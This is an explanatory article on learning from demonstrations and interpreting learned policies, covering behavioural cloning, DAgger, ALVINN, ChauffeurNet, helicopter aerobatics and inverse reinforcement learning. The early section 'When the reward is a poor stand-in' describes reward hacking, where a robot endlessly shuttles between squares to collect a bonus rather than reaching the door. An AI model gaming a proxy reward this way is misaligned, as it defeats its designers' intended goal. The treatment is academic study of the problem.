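# Learning from demonstrations and understanding learned policies in deep reinforcement learning

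## Agents, rewards, demonstrations and what it means to understand a policy

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a neural network to choose actions and learns by trial and error which ones earn a high numerical score. The program, together with any machine it controls, is the agent. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games and to move robots. Many agents also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task being done, usually by a person. The practice goes back at least to the late 1980s, when a neural network learned to steer a van from examples of human driving.

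Either kind of training produces a network that performs a task, often well, but no written explanation of how it does so. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that people need to be able to inspect what an agent has learned before deploying it for uses such as driving and medicine. Much research now aims to make this possible.

### A robot crossing a room

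A robot is in a room made up of three squares in a row, A, B and C, with a door just beyond C. It starts in A. Its state is the information it needs to choose its next move, which here is only the square it occupies. Its possible actions are to go forward, go back or wait. It receives a reward of 10 for going through the door, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one whole run. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. The usual symbol for a policy is π, and π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s.

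Training aims at a high total reward over the run, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes forward three times collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return from A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return if the robot starts there and follows its policy. For the policy "always go forward", V is 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C. A policy that waits at random one time in five has a lower value in A, about 7.5. Q(s, a) is the average return if the robot takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Under the always-forward policy, Q(A, forward) is 8.1 and Q(A, wait) is 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3, so waiting is worse. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience and then pick the action with the highest estimate. *An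 Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) develops the same definitions at length with similar grid worlds.

A small table can hold every value in this room, but a robot with a camera meets far more distinct images than any table could list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, called "deep" because it has several layers. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After training adjusts the weights, the network can respond sensibly to images it has never received before, at least if they resemble the old ones. However, the policy now consists of a great many numbers, few of which a reader can interpret.

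### When the reward is a poor stand-in

The reward a designer writes down may not match what the designer wants. Suppose the robot learns slowly and its designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every entry into C, to encourage progress. Going straight to the door now returns 2.7 + 8.1 = 10.8. Shuttling between C and B forever returns more, 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2, so the best policy under the new reward never leaves the room.

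Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in principle. However, the condition is very strict because it covers every possible policy, including many that no training process would produce.

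*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold. It counts an agent as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving, would get. In the room, a robot that copies a person walking to the door has a true return of 8.1 and the shuttling robot has a true return of 0, so the shuttling robot counts as reward hacking. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. The bonus for entering C differs from the true reward even on the demonstrated route, but it does no harm there because the person enters C once and goes on to the door. It does harm when the robot turns back to collect it again. Nobody demonstrating the task would do that, so the demonstrations would not have exposed the flaw.

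### Two ways to use a demonstration

Suppose a person now steers the robot across the room with a joystick, several times over, while a computer records each state and the action the person took in it. The simplest use of the recording is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state. With M recorded pairs, training lowers this quantity, the cloning loss:

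Loss = −(1/M) × Σ ln π(a | s)

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs. A pair adds less to it when the policy gives the person's action a higher probability. It adds 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The chance that the policy would reproduce every recorded action is a product of M probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a more convenient sum, and the minus sign makes a lower number better. The derivation treats the pairs as independent, although successive moments of one run are not. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, designers commonly replace the negative logarithm with the squared difference between the policy's action and the person's.

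The cloning loss doesn't measure the consequences of an action. If a policy goes forward with probability 0.98 where the person always did, its loss is only 0.02 per step, but the chance of at least one departure over a hundred such steps is about 87 per cent. A departure may be harmless, or it may take the robot into states that no demonstration covers. The second case is one source of distribution shift, the difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Sensor noise or a rearranged room can also cause it. Small mistakes can then compound, and a training loop called DAgger counters this by having the expert label the situations the learner has reached. The demonstrations may also be poor. People hesitate and overshoot turns, and as Santana points out, a perfect copy will reproduce these flaws.

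Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recording to infer the reward that the person seems to pursue, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy that does well on that reward. If someone moves the door to the other end of the room, a copying robot that has only learned "forward in A, forward in B, forward in C" ends up against a wall. A robot whose inferred reward is "reach the door" can turn round if it can detect the door. But "reach the right-hand end" fits the original recording just as well, and demonstrations often fit several rewards. Even with a correct reward, an agent may still learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

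Some methods combine copying with trial and error. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's, and the learner earns more reward as its runs become harder to distinguish. The expert only has to record demonstrations, but the learner needs a lot of practice, which can be risky on a physical machine.

### How far one policy departs from another

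Designers who start from a copied policy and then train it on reward often want to keep the result close to the original, the base policy. They need a measure of closeness, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

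Say that in square C the base policy goes forward with probability 0.99 and back with probability 0.01, while the policy after training on reward does each half the time. Taking the new policy as P and the base policy as Q gives

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats.

Swapping them gives

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats.

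So KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of the policies matters in practice. KL(new, base) is larger almost entirely because the new policy often goes back, which the base policy hardly ever does. If the base policy never went back, KL(new, base) would be infinite, while KL(base, new) would be only 0.69. A penalty on KL(new, base) therefore strongly discourages actions that the base policy rarely or never takes.

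Apart from a constant that depends only on the demonstrator, the cloning loss estimates the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(demonstrator, learner), averaged over the demonstrated states. It becomes large when the learner gives very low probability to an action the demonstrator takes, but stays small when the learner occasionally takes an action the demonstrator never took, as the example of the 2 per cent departures showed. These occasional extra actions may well be the bigger safety concern.

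### Readable policies and explanations made afterwards

An engineer who wants to understand a policy can build one that people can read, or can train an opaque one and try to explain it later. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for something done to a trained model from outside. In the example of the three squares, the single line "go forward" is a readable policy. Readability depends on size as well as form. Nobody can follow a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests, if it is deep enough. A person could, however, work through a neural network by hand if it had only a few hidden units.

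*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. It lists 54 works on policies that are understandable from the start and 34 on surrogates, which are separate, readable models that imitate an opaque policy.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models afterwards when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could reproduce most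 of the predictions, even though the model does not use race.

The argument seems sound for fidelity, but it no longer applies if the engineers discard the network and deploy the readable copy, because the copy is then the policy. Rudin's claim that readable models usually lose no accuracy is harder to apply to agents. She supports it mostly with data that has meaningful columns, such as criminal records and the maintenance history of electrical cables. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she expects that designers can build some interpretability into those models too. Agents that act on camera images or game screens are among the hard cases, and researchers who study them often have to work with the trained network as it is.

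### From describing behaviour to testing a cause

If a robot reaches the door in 50 runs out of 50, that describes its behaviour but does not establish the internal cause, such as a network that detects the door and steers towards it. A robot that steers towards the brightest part of the camera image would have done equally well if the door happened to be the brightest part.

Researchers have several tools for understanding a learned policy. A saliency map marks which parts of the input most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur one small patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. A probe is a small model trained to detect a chosen concept, such as "door on the right", from the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, in the environment or inside the network, made to see what else changes.

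It is easy to read too much into saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that had used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The best-known explanation concerned Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents open a tunnel through the bricks, and observers had concluded from the high saliency around it that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues used an editable version of the game to shift the bricks, and the tunnel with them, sideways. If the network had recognised the tunnel itself, the high saliency should have moved with it. Instead, the saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The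 experiment measured saliency and not where the ball went, so it removes a piece of evidence for aiming but does not prove that the agent never aims.

Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game, is in some ways more damaging. The saliency maps marked the displayed score as important almost throughout. The researchers tampered with the score in four ways, for instance by freezing it or resetting it to zero at intervals. Each change altered the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as before. Agents that behaved differently thus produced similar maps, which show what input matters but not how the network uses it. Rudin makes a related point with an image classifier, whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

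Probes test whether information can be extracted from a network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high accuracy means the information is present, but does not show that the model depends on it. Low accuracy is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the researcher must choose the property in advance. A researcher who probes only for "door on the right" will not discover a reliance on bright patches.

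Intervening on a network's internal activity can help show whether the network uses the information a probe detects. For example, if a probe's output is "door on the right", a researcher can alter the activity until the output is "door on the left" and let the robot continue. If the robot turns round, that is evidence that its network uses this information. If it carries on as before, the information was probably present but unused, or the edit missed the part of the network that uses it.

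### Two questions about safety

A person who shows a robot the way to the door also shows it, by omission, much of what to leave alone. An agent that copies demonstrations learns this restraint most reliably in situations like the recorded ones, and later training on a badly chosen reward can erode it. The agent copies the demonstrators' faults along with their skill. Judging whether demonstrations keep an agent's behaviour acceptable therefore requires knowing what the demonstrators did, as well as evidence from unfamiliar situations and from agents later trained on reward.

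One way to judge an inspection method is by whether it reveals a fault before the fault does harm. Correctly explaining a fault after an accident is weak evidence that the same method would have given a warning, because researchers by then know what to look for. For the robot, a warning would mean discovering its tendency to move toward bright patches while the door was still the brightest thing in the room.

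## Cars that copy human drivers

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network that steered a van. The van, called the Navlab, was a modified Chevrolet that carried its own computers. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes a first version of the network with three inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units representing turns from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the turn whose unit was most active.

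Collecting real images of enough roads in enough conditions looked impractical, so Pomerleau trained this version of the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct turn. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus. But the artificial scenes took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends did badly on a sharp real one.

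### Five minutes of lessons

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) replaced the artificial scenes with a human driver. The network no longer used laser input and was smaller, with 960 camera pixels as input, 5 hidden units, 30 outputs and fewer than 5,000 connections. It was trained by behavioural cloning: while a person drove, the network received the current camera image as input and the person's steering direction as the correct answer.

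Recordings of competent driving turned out to be incomplete training data. People keep to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge, which the network needs because it will sometimes drift when it drives alone. Long straight stretches also fill the training data with nearly identical images, and the network can lose what it had learned about bends and steer straight ahead everywhere.

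Pomerleau created the missing examples by using software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. The software moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each apparent position. Each recorded moment thus produced 15 training examples.

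The system kept a store of 200 scenes so that straight roads would not crowd out bends. Each batch of 15 new examples replaced the ten scenes on which the network made the smallest errors, plus five chosen at random. The random replacements guarded against drivers' occasional, momentary steering mistakes. The network cannot fit such examples, so they would have accumulated if only the scenes with the smallest errors were replaced.

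After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow the same road, including stretches not covered in training, at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection.

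The shifted images work because simple geometry determines both the new image and the correct steering response. They cover little besides sideways drift, and no similar method shows what a driver would have done if the car ahead had braked.

ALVINN was also small enough to inspect. When all the training roads had the same width, Pomerleau found hidden units whose weights matched the shape of a whole road. When the widths varied, he found units that responded to a single road edge. He also fed the first version a constant laser image with no obstacles. The driving did not get noticeably worse, so the network could follow a road without information from its laser.

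### How small errors add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how badly an agent that copies an expert can perform when its training data contain only the expert's own runs. The bound is easy to derive if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a step spent off the road. Let e be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

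Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be, so the error rate e applies. The chance of a mistake at any of the T steps is therefore at most e × T. After a mistake the learner may be in states that no demonstration covers, and e gives no information about its behaviour there. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which comes to at most T. Multiplying the two gives

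extra cost ≤ eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 0.1, and the extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. Doubling T quadruples the bound on the extra cost.

Corrective training can replace this with a bound that grows in proportion to T. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) measure e in the states that the learner itself reaches. They define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their proof starts with a run by the expert and hands the steps over to the learner one at a time. Each handover changes a single action. The learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability e, and when it does, it adds at most u to the cost. After T handovers the learner drives the whole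 run, and the extra cost is at most ueT. If u is 1, the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of corrective training, because the two error rates apply to different states. An error of 0.001 is easier to reach on a skilled driver's smooth laps than across the awkward positions a learner gets into.

Both figures are also worst cases. Ross and colleagues note that on some problems cloning does incur a cost that grows with T², so nobody can improve the general bound. On many tasks, though, the cost is lower. A van that drifts slightly and steers back, for example, incurs almost no cost from its mistake. The cloning bound also stops being informative quite soon. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so 100 steps took four seconds. With e = 0.001, the bound for any run longer than 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, exceeds T, which is already the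 highest cost a run can have.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method for getting the better bound is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and a computer records each state and the expert's action in it.
2. The learner trains on this record.
3. The learner performs the task, and the computer records the states it reaches.
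4. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
5. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the designers keep whichever policy does best in a final check.

In some versions, the expert shares control during step 3, especially in the early rounds. Without this help, a barely trained policy may spend most of its run in bad states that a better policy would never reach.

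The accompanying theorem states that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learner's policies has an error on the states it visits that is close to the lowest error any single policy could reach on all the data. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which a linear controller can have. A deep network's loss doesn't have this shape, so only the intuition and experiments support using DAgger with deep networks.

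The first experiment used a racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer five times a second from a tiny version of the game image, and a person supplied the correct steering. The cloned policy did not improve with more data because the person's laps were much alike, so extra laps contained almost nothing about recovering from an error. With an earlier corrective method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

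In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting free from beside one. DAgger collected those examples when its own policy got Mario stuck. Its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages of about 4,250 and beat every other learner in the comparison.

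The correction mattered less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. The program used its guess at each letter to help identify the next. Ordinary training reached 83.6 per cent accuracy and DAgger 85.5 per cent. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so errors could not compound much.

The linear bound relies on mistakes being recoverable. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to eT². A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but a real car does not. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes a related point about earlier formal work on imitation, which assumed that the learner could always start again. This assumption holds for a driving agent that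 gets a new car after each crash, but not for one with a single car. The paper's imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure.

DAgger also needs many labels from its expert, about 20,000 over the twenty rounds of the kart experiment. The 100,000 labels in the Mario experiment were easy to get because a program produced them, and automatic labelling later made DAgger useful for turning neural networks into decision trees. For a person, labelling is slow and rather unnatural, since they have to say how they would steer while the vehicle does something else. On a real road, step 3 also means letting a partly trained policy drive into dangerous situations. In later robot work, a person takes over the controls when needed.

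### The brake light on the dashboard

Compounding error can turn a small mistake into a large one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a cloned policy can be badly wrong from the start and still predict the demonstrations very well.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well in the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

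The wrong rule can score well on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver makes five stops, braking for 20 frames each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and at the first frame after each stop, when the light is still on. That makes 10 errors, or 99 per cent accuracy. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because it sets off with the light off and only braking turns the light on.

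*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard in this same case as a hidden common cause, because it makes the driver brake and the braking turns on the light. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the light would still predict braking in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one policy the normal input and another the same input plus the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the other policy but played worse.

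They found the same pattern in earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better but drove worse, so a developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have chosen the worse driver. The network without the path drove almost twice as far (269 against 145 in the study's units), needed fewer interventions (1.3 against 2.9) and had fewer collisions (3.4 against 6.5). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so that difference is weak evidence by itself, but the network with less information did better on all three measures.

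As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, with the others blanked out. They then run it with different subsets, record the total reward of each run, and fit a simple model that estimates how much each input helps or hurts. On the two control tasks, this recovered the correct set of inputs within tens of runs. A variant that queries the expert about well-chosen states also worked on those tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels on the easier task and tens of thousands on the harder one. The variant failed on the Atari games. The tests also used nuisance inputs that the researchers had added, and a real camera image doesn't divide so neatly into separate inputs.

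Pomerleau had encountered a version of this problem in the first ALVINN. The network received a number for the road's relative brightness in the previous image and had to output the same quantity for the current one. The two are nearly always equal, so the network could have copied the number to its output. He set the input at random early in training, which forced the network to determine the brightness from the image.

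### From pure copying to rewards

Thirty years after ALVINN, researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo tested how well behavioural cloning would work with a very large recording of driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a simplified map seen from above, on which other software had drawn the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, so the network did not have to interpret camera images. Its output was a path for the next few moments, which a separate controller turned into steering and acceleration.

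Even so, pure cloning was not enough. For instance, when a vehicle was parked on a narrow street, the car would get stuck or hit it, even though there was room to pass.

Bansal and colleagues made several changes, including adding artificial departures from the recorded driving. They moved a point in the middle of a path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This generalizes ALVINN's sideways shift. The simplified map made it possible, because moving a box on a map is much easier than redrawing a camera image. They gave the artificial examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

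Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The researchers deliberately kept these paths and added penalties to the training loss, including one for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user. The recordings contained no collisions, so the need to avoid them had only been implicit in the data.

Another change addressed causal confusion. The network also received the car's recent path, and it could learn to stop at stop signs only when that path showed the car already slowing down. Such a network would never begin to slow down. The researchers therefore removed the past path from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so the network had to use the scene to determine when to stop. De Haan and colleagues later found that this kind of random removal helped in some of their tests, though less than searching for the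 right inputs.

With these changes the network drove a real car past stop signs, traffic lights and other road users. Bansal and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, but they expected that it might be needed for situations such as merging, where drivers react to one another.

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. It sorted test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38 per cent fewer failures than imitation alone.

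Imitation and reward make up for each other's weaknesses. A reward can penalise crashes that don't appear in the recordings. But a car could maximise a reward that only penalises crashes by never moving, and imitation discourages this because the recorded drivers do move. The reported gain is relative and was measured in test scenarios, so it doesn't establish how safe such a policy would be on public roads.

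### When copying is enough

The eT² bound gave cloning a reputation for failing on long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that task length does not matter if training uses the logarithmic cloning loss and three other conditions hold. The total penalty for a run must have a fixed limit, the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, and that policy must not become harder to learn as the task gets longer.

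The first condition lowers the bound from eT² to eT by fixing the penalty for a failed run at 1, however long the run is. In the old bound, the penalty can be as large as T, so it can grow with the length of the run.

The second factor disappears because longer demonstrations contain more data. Suppose 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each bring the error e down to 0.001, so the chance of a mistake in one run is about 0.1. If each demonstration had 1,000 steps instead, there would be ten times as many actions. If one policy applies at every step, all these actions help to train it, and e could fall to about 0.0001. The chance of a mistake in one run would then still be about 0.1. Both analyses can be right because Ross and Bagnell's holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer, while the newer one holds the number of demonstrations fixed.

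Steering raises a further difficulty because angles are continuous. A learner that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the driver perfectly, but one that outputs an angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. Almost every run therefore departs from the demonstrated one at the first step, and the learner's success depends on whether the gap then closes or widens.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, prove that the gap between the learner's path and the expert's can widen exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the expert's policy is smooth and the vehicle would damp out small disturbances if left alone. The demonstrations show the learner what to do on the expert's path but hardly constrain how it reacts just beside it, and a slightly wrong reaction can push the vehicle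 further away. If the gap grew by 5 per cent per step, an initial error of one millimetre would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The two results do not conflict, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner's runs to coincide with the expert's most of the time, and small errors in a continuous action prevent that. The negative result holds for learners that use only the expert's data and produce simple, smooth policies, when the demonstrations stay within a narrow band of states. It can fail to hold when the demonstrations spread more widely, which may partly explain why shifted images helped ALVINN so much.

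Foster and colleagues' requirement that the learner can represent the expert's policy is also often unmet in practice. A human driver can hear a siren or glance over a shoulder, but a network with one forward camera can do neither. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and it has to practise in the environment to find out which are serious.

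## A helicopter that infers what its pilot wanted

The cars learned to repeat what a driver did, but in the 2000s Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng at Stanford University used demonstrations to work out what a pilot was trying to do, so that a computer could do it more accurately. They used a competition-class model helicopter a little over a metre long. Garett Oku, an expert radio-control pilot, gave the demonstrations, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*.

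One of his stunts was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings quickly back and forth in place, like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers first tried to write down the path by hand, which had worked to some extent for flips and rolls but failed repeatedly for the tic-toc. Pitch, thrust and sideways movement affect one another in complicated ways, and a path that looks right on paper may be impossible to fly.

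### Five imperfect flights

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng used demonstrations instead. Oku flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they typically kept the best five or so. None was perfect, but the errors differed from flight to flight.

*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) treats the intended path as unknown and each flight as a distorted recording of it. Its model allows for the pilot flying some stretches faster or slower than intended and for the helicopter drifting gradually out of position. It treats the remaining differences as random error. Averaging the flights moment by moment would not have removed the errors in them. If the helicopter is upside down after three seconds in one flight and already upright again in another, the average would put it on its side.

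The intended path must also be roughly flyable. The researchers built a crude model of the helicopter's motion from about 20 minutes of flight data. The model ignored the airflow around the helicopter, and during violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by one to two times the acceleration due to gravity. Once the flights were lined up, the same errors appeared at the same points in each flight, so the algorithm could learn a correction for every point on the path.

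Lining up the flights and estimating the intended path each depend on the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It estimates the path from the current alignment, realigns each flight to that path, and repeats. It can also use advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The loops in the inferred path were rounder than the ones Oku had flown, even though the advice did not include that loops should be round.

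The reward then penalised departures from the inferred path. The controller flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. In rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the researchers' earlier controller, which followed a handwritten path. In its first complete airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres from the target path. This distance fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers used data from its flights to improve the model of its motion.

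Oku agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. His opinion is useful evidence because he knew what he had meant to fly. How closely the controller followed the target is weaker evidence, because the researchers' own algorithm had produced the target. Scores from independent judges would have been stronger evidence than either.

The helicopter also flew a stunt called chaos, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees a second. The researchers used demonstrations of ordinary flips for this, so the helicopter performed a manoeuvre that was not in the recordings.

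### From a path to a reward

Coates and colleagues distinguish their method, which extracts a path, from inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) classifies the helicopter work as behavioural cloning combined with a model of the machine. A fixed path suits an airshow but would not suit a motorway, where traffic differs on every trip. A learner there needs to know how the driver weighs speed against distance from other cars.

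Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the general problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a policy, they looked for rewards under which no other policy would do better, and found that many rewards usually qualify. They therefore picked the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This choice is sensible, but it does not show that the person was pursuing that reward.

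Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can often do without the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as being in the middle lane or being too close to another car. For any policy, the learner can add up each feature over a run, with later moments counting for less, and average over many runs. These averages are the policy's feature expectations, μ. If w is the list of weights, the policy's expected return is

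w · μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

Suppose an expert's feature expectations are 8 for the middle lane and 0.2 for being too close, and a learner's are 7.7 and 0.6. The distance between these two pairs of numbers is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The theory requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so the two returns can differ by at most 0.5. With weights of 0.3 and −0.7, for example, the expert gets 2.26 and the learner 1.89. A learner that closely matches the expert's feature expectations therefore performs about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

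The algorithm finds such a learner as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

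When the algorithm stops, at least one of its policies comes within ε of the expert's return under the true reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is limited and grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. They also give a sufficient number of demonstrations, which is about 1,750 for two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the helicopter needed far fewer because its designers assumed much more about the task.

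The guarantee covers the final result but not the policies tried along the way. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used 24 features and found that the weights from intermediate rounds often produced policies that were unsafe to fly. These weights are chosen to distinguish the expert from earlier attempts, so they can be poor estimates of what the pilot wants. The researchers eventually adjusted the weights by hand until the flights resembled the pilot's.

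A mixed policy that chooses at random between a reckless driver and an overcautious one could match an expert's averages even though neither drives like the expert. If the features omit something important, the policy and the expert may also differ in quality despite the match.

### Probabilities over routes

Many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. When actions have predictable results, this gives each trajectory the probability

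P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

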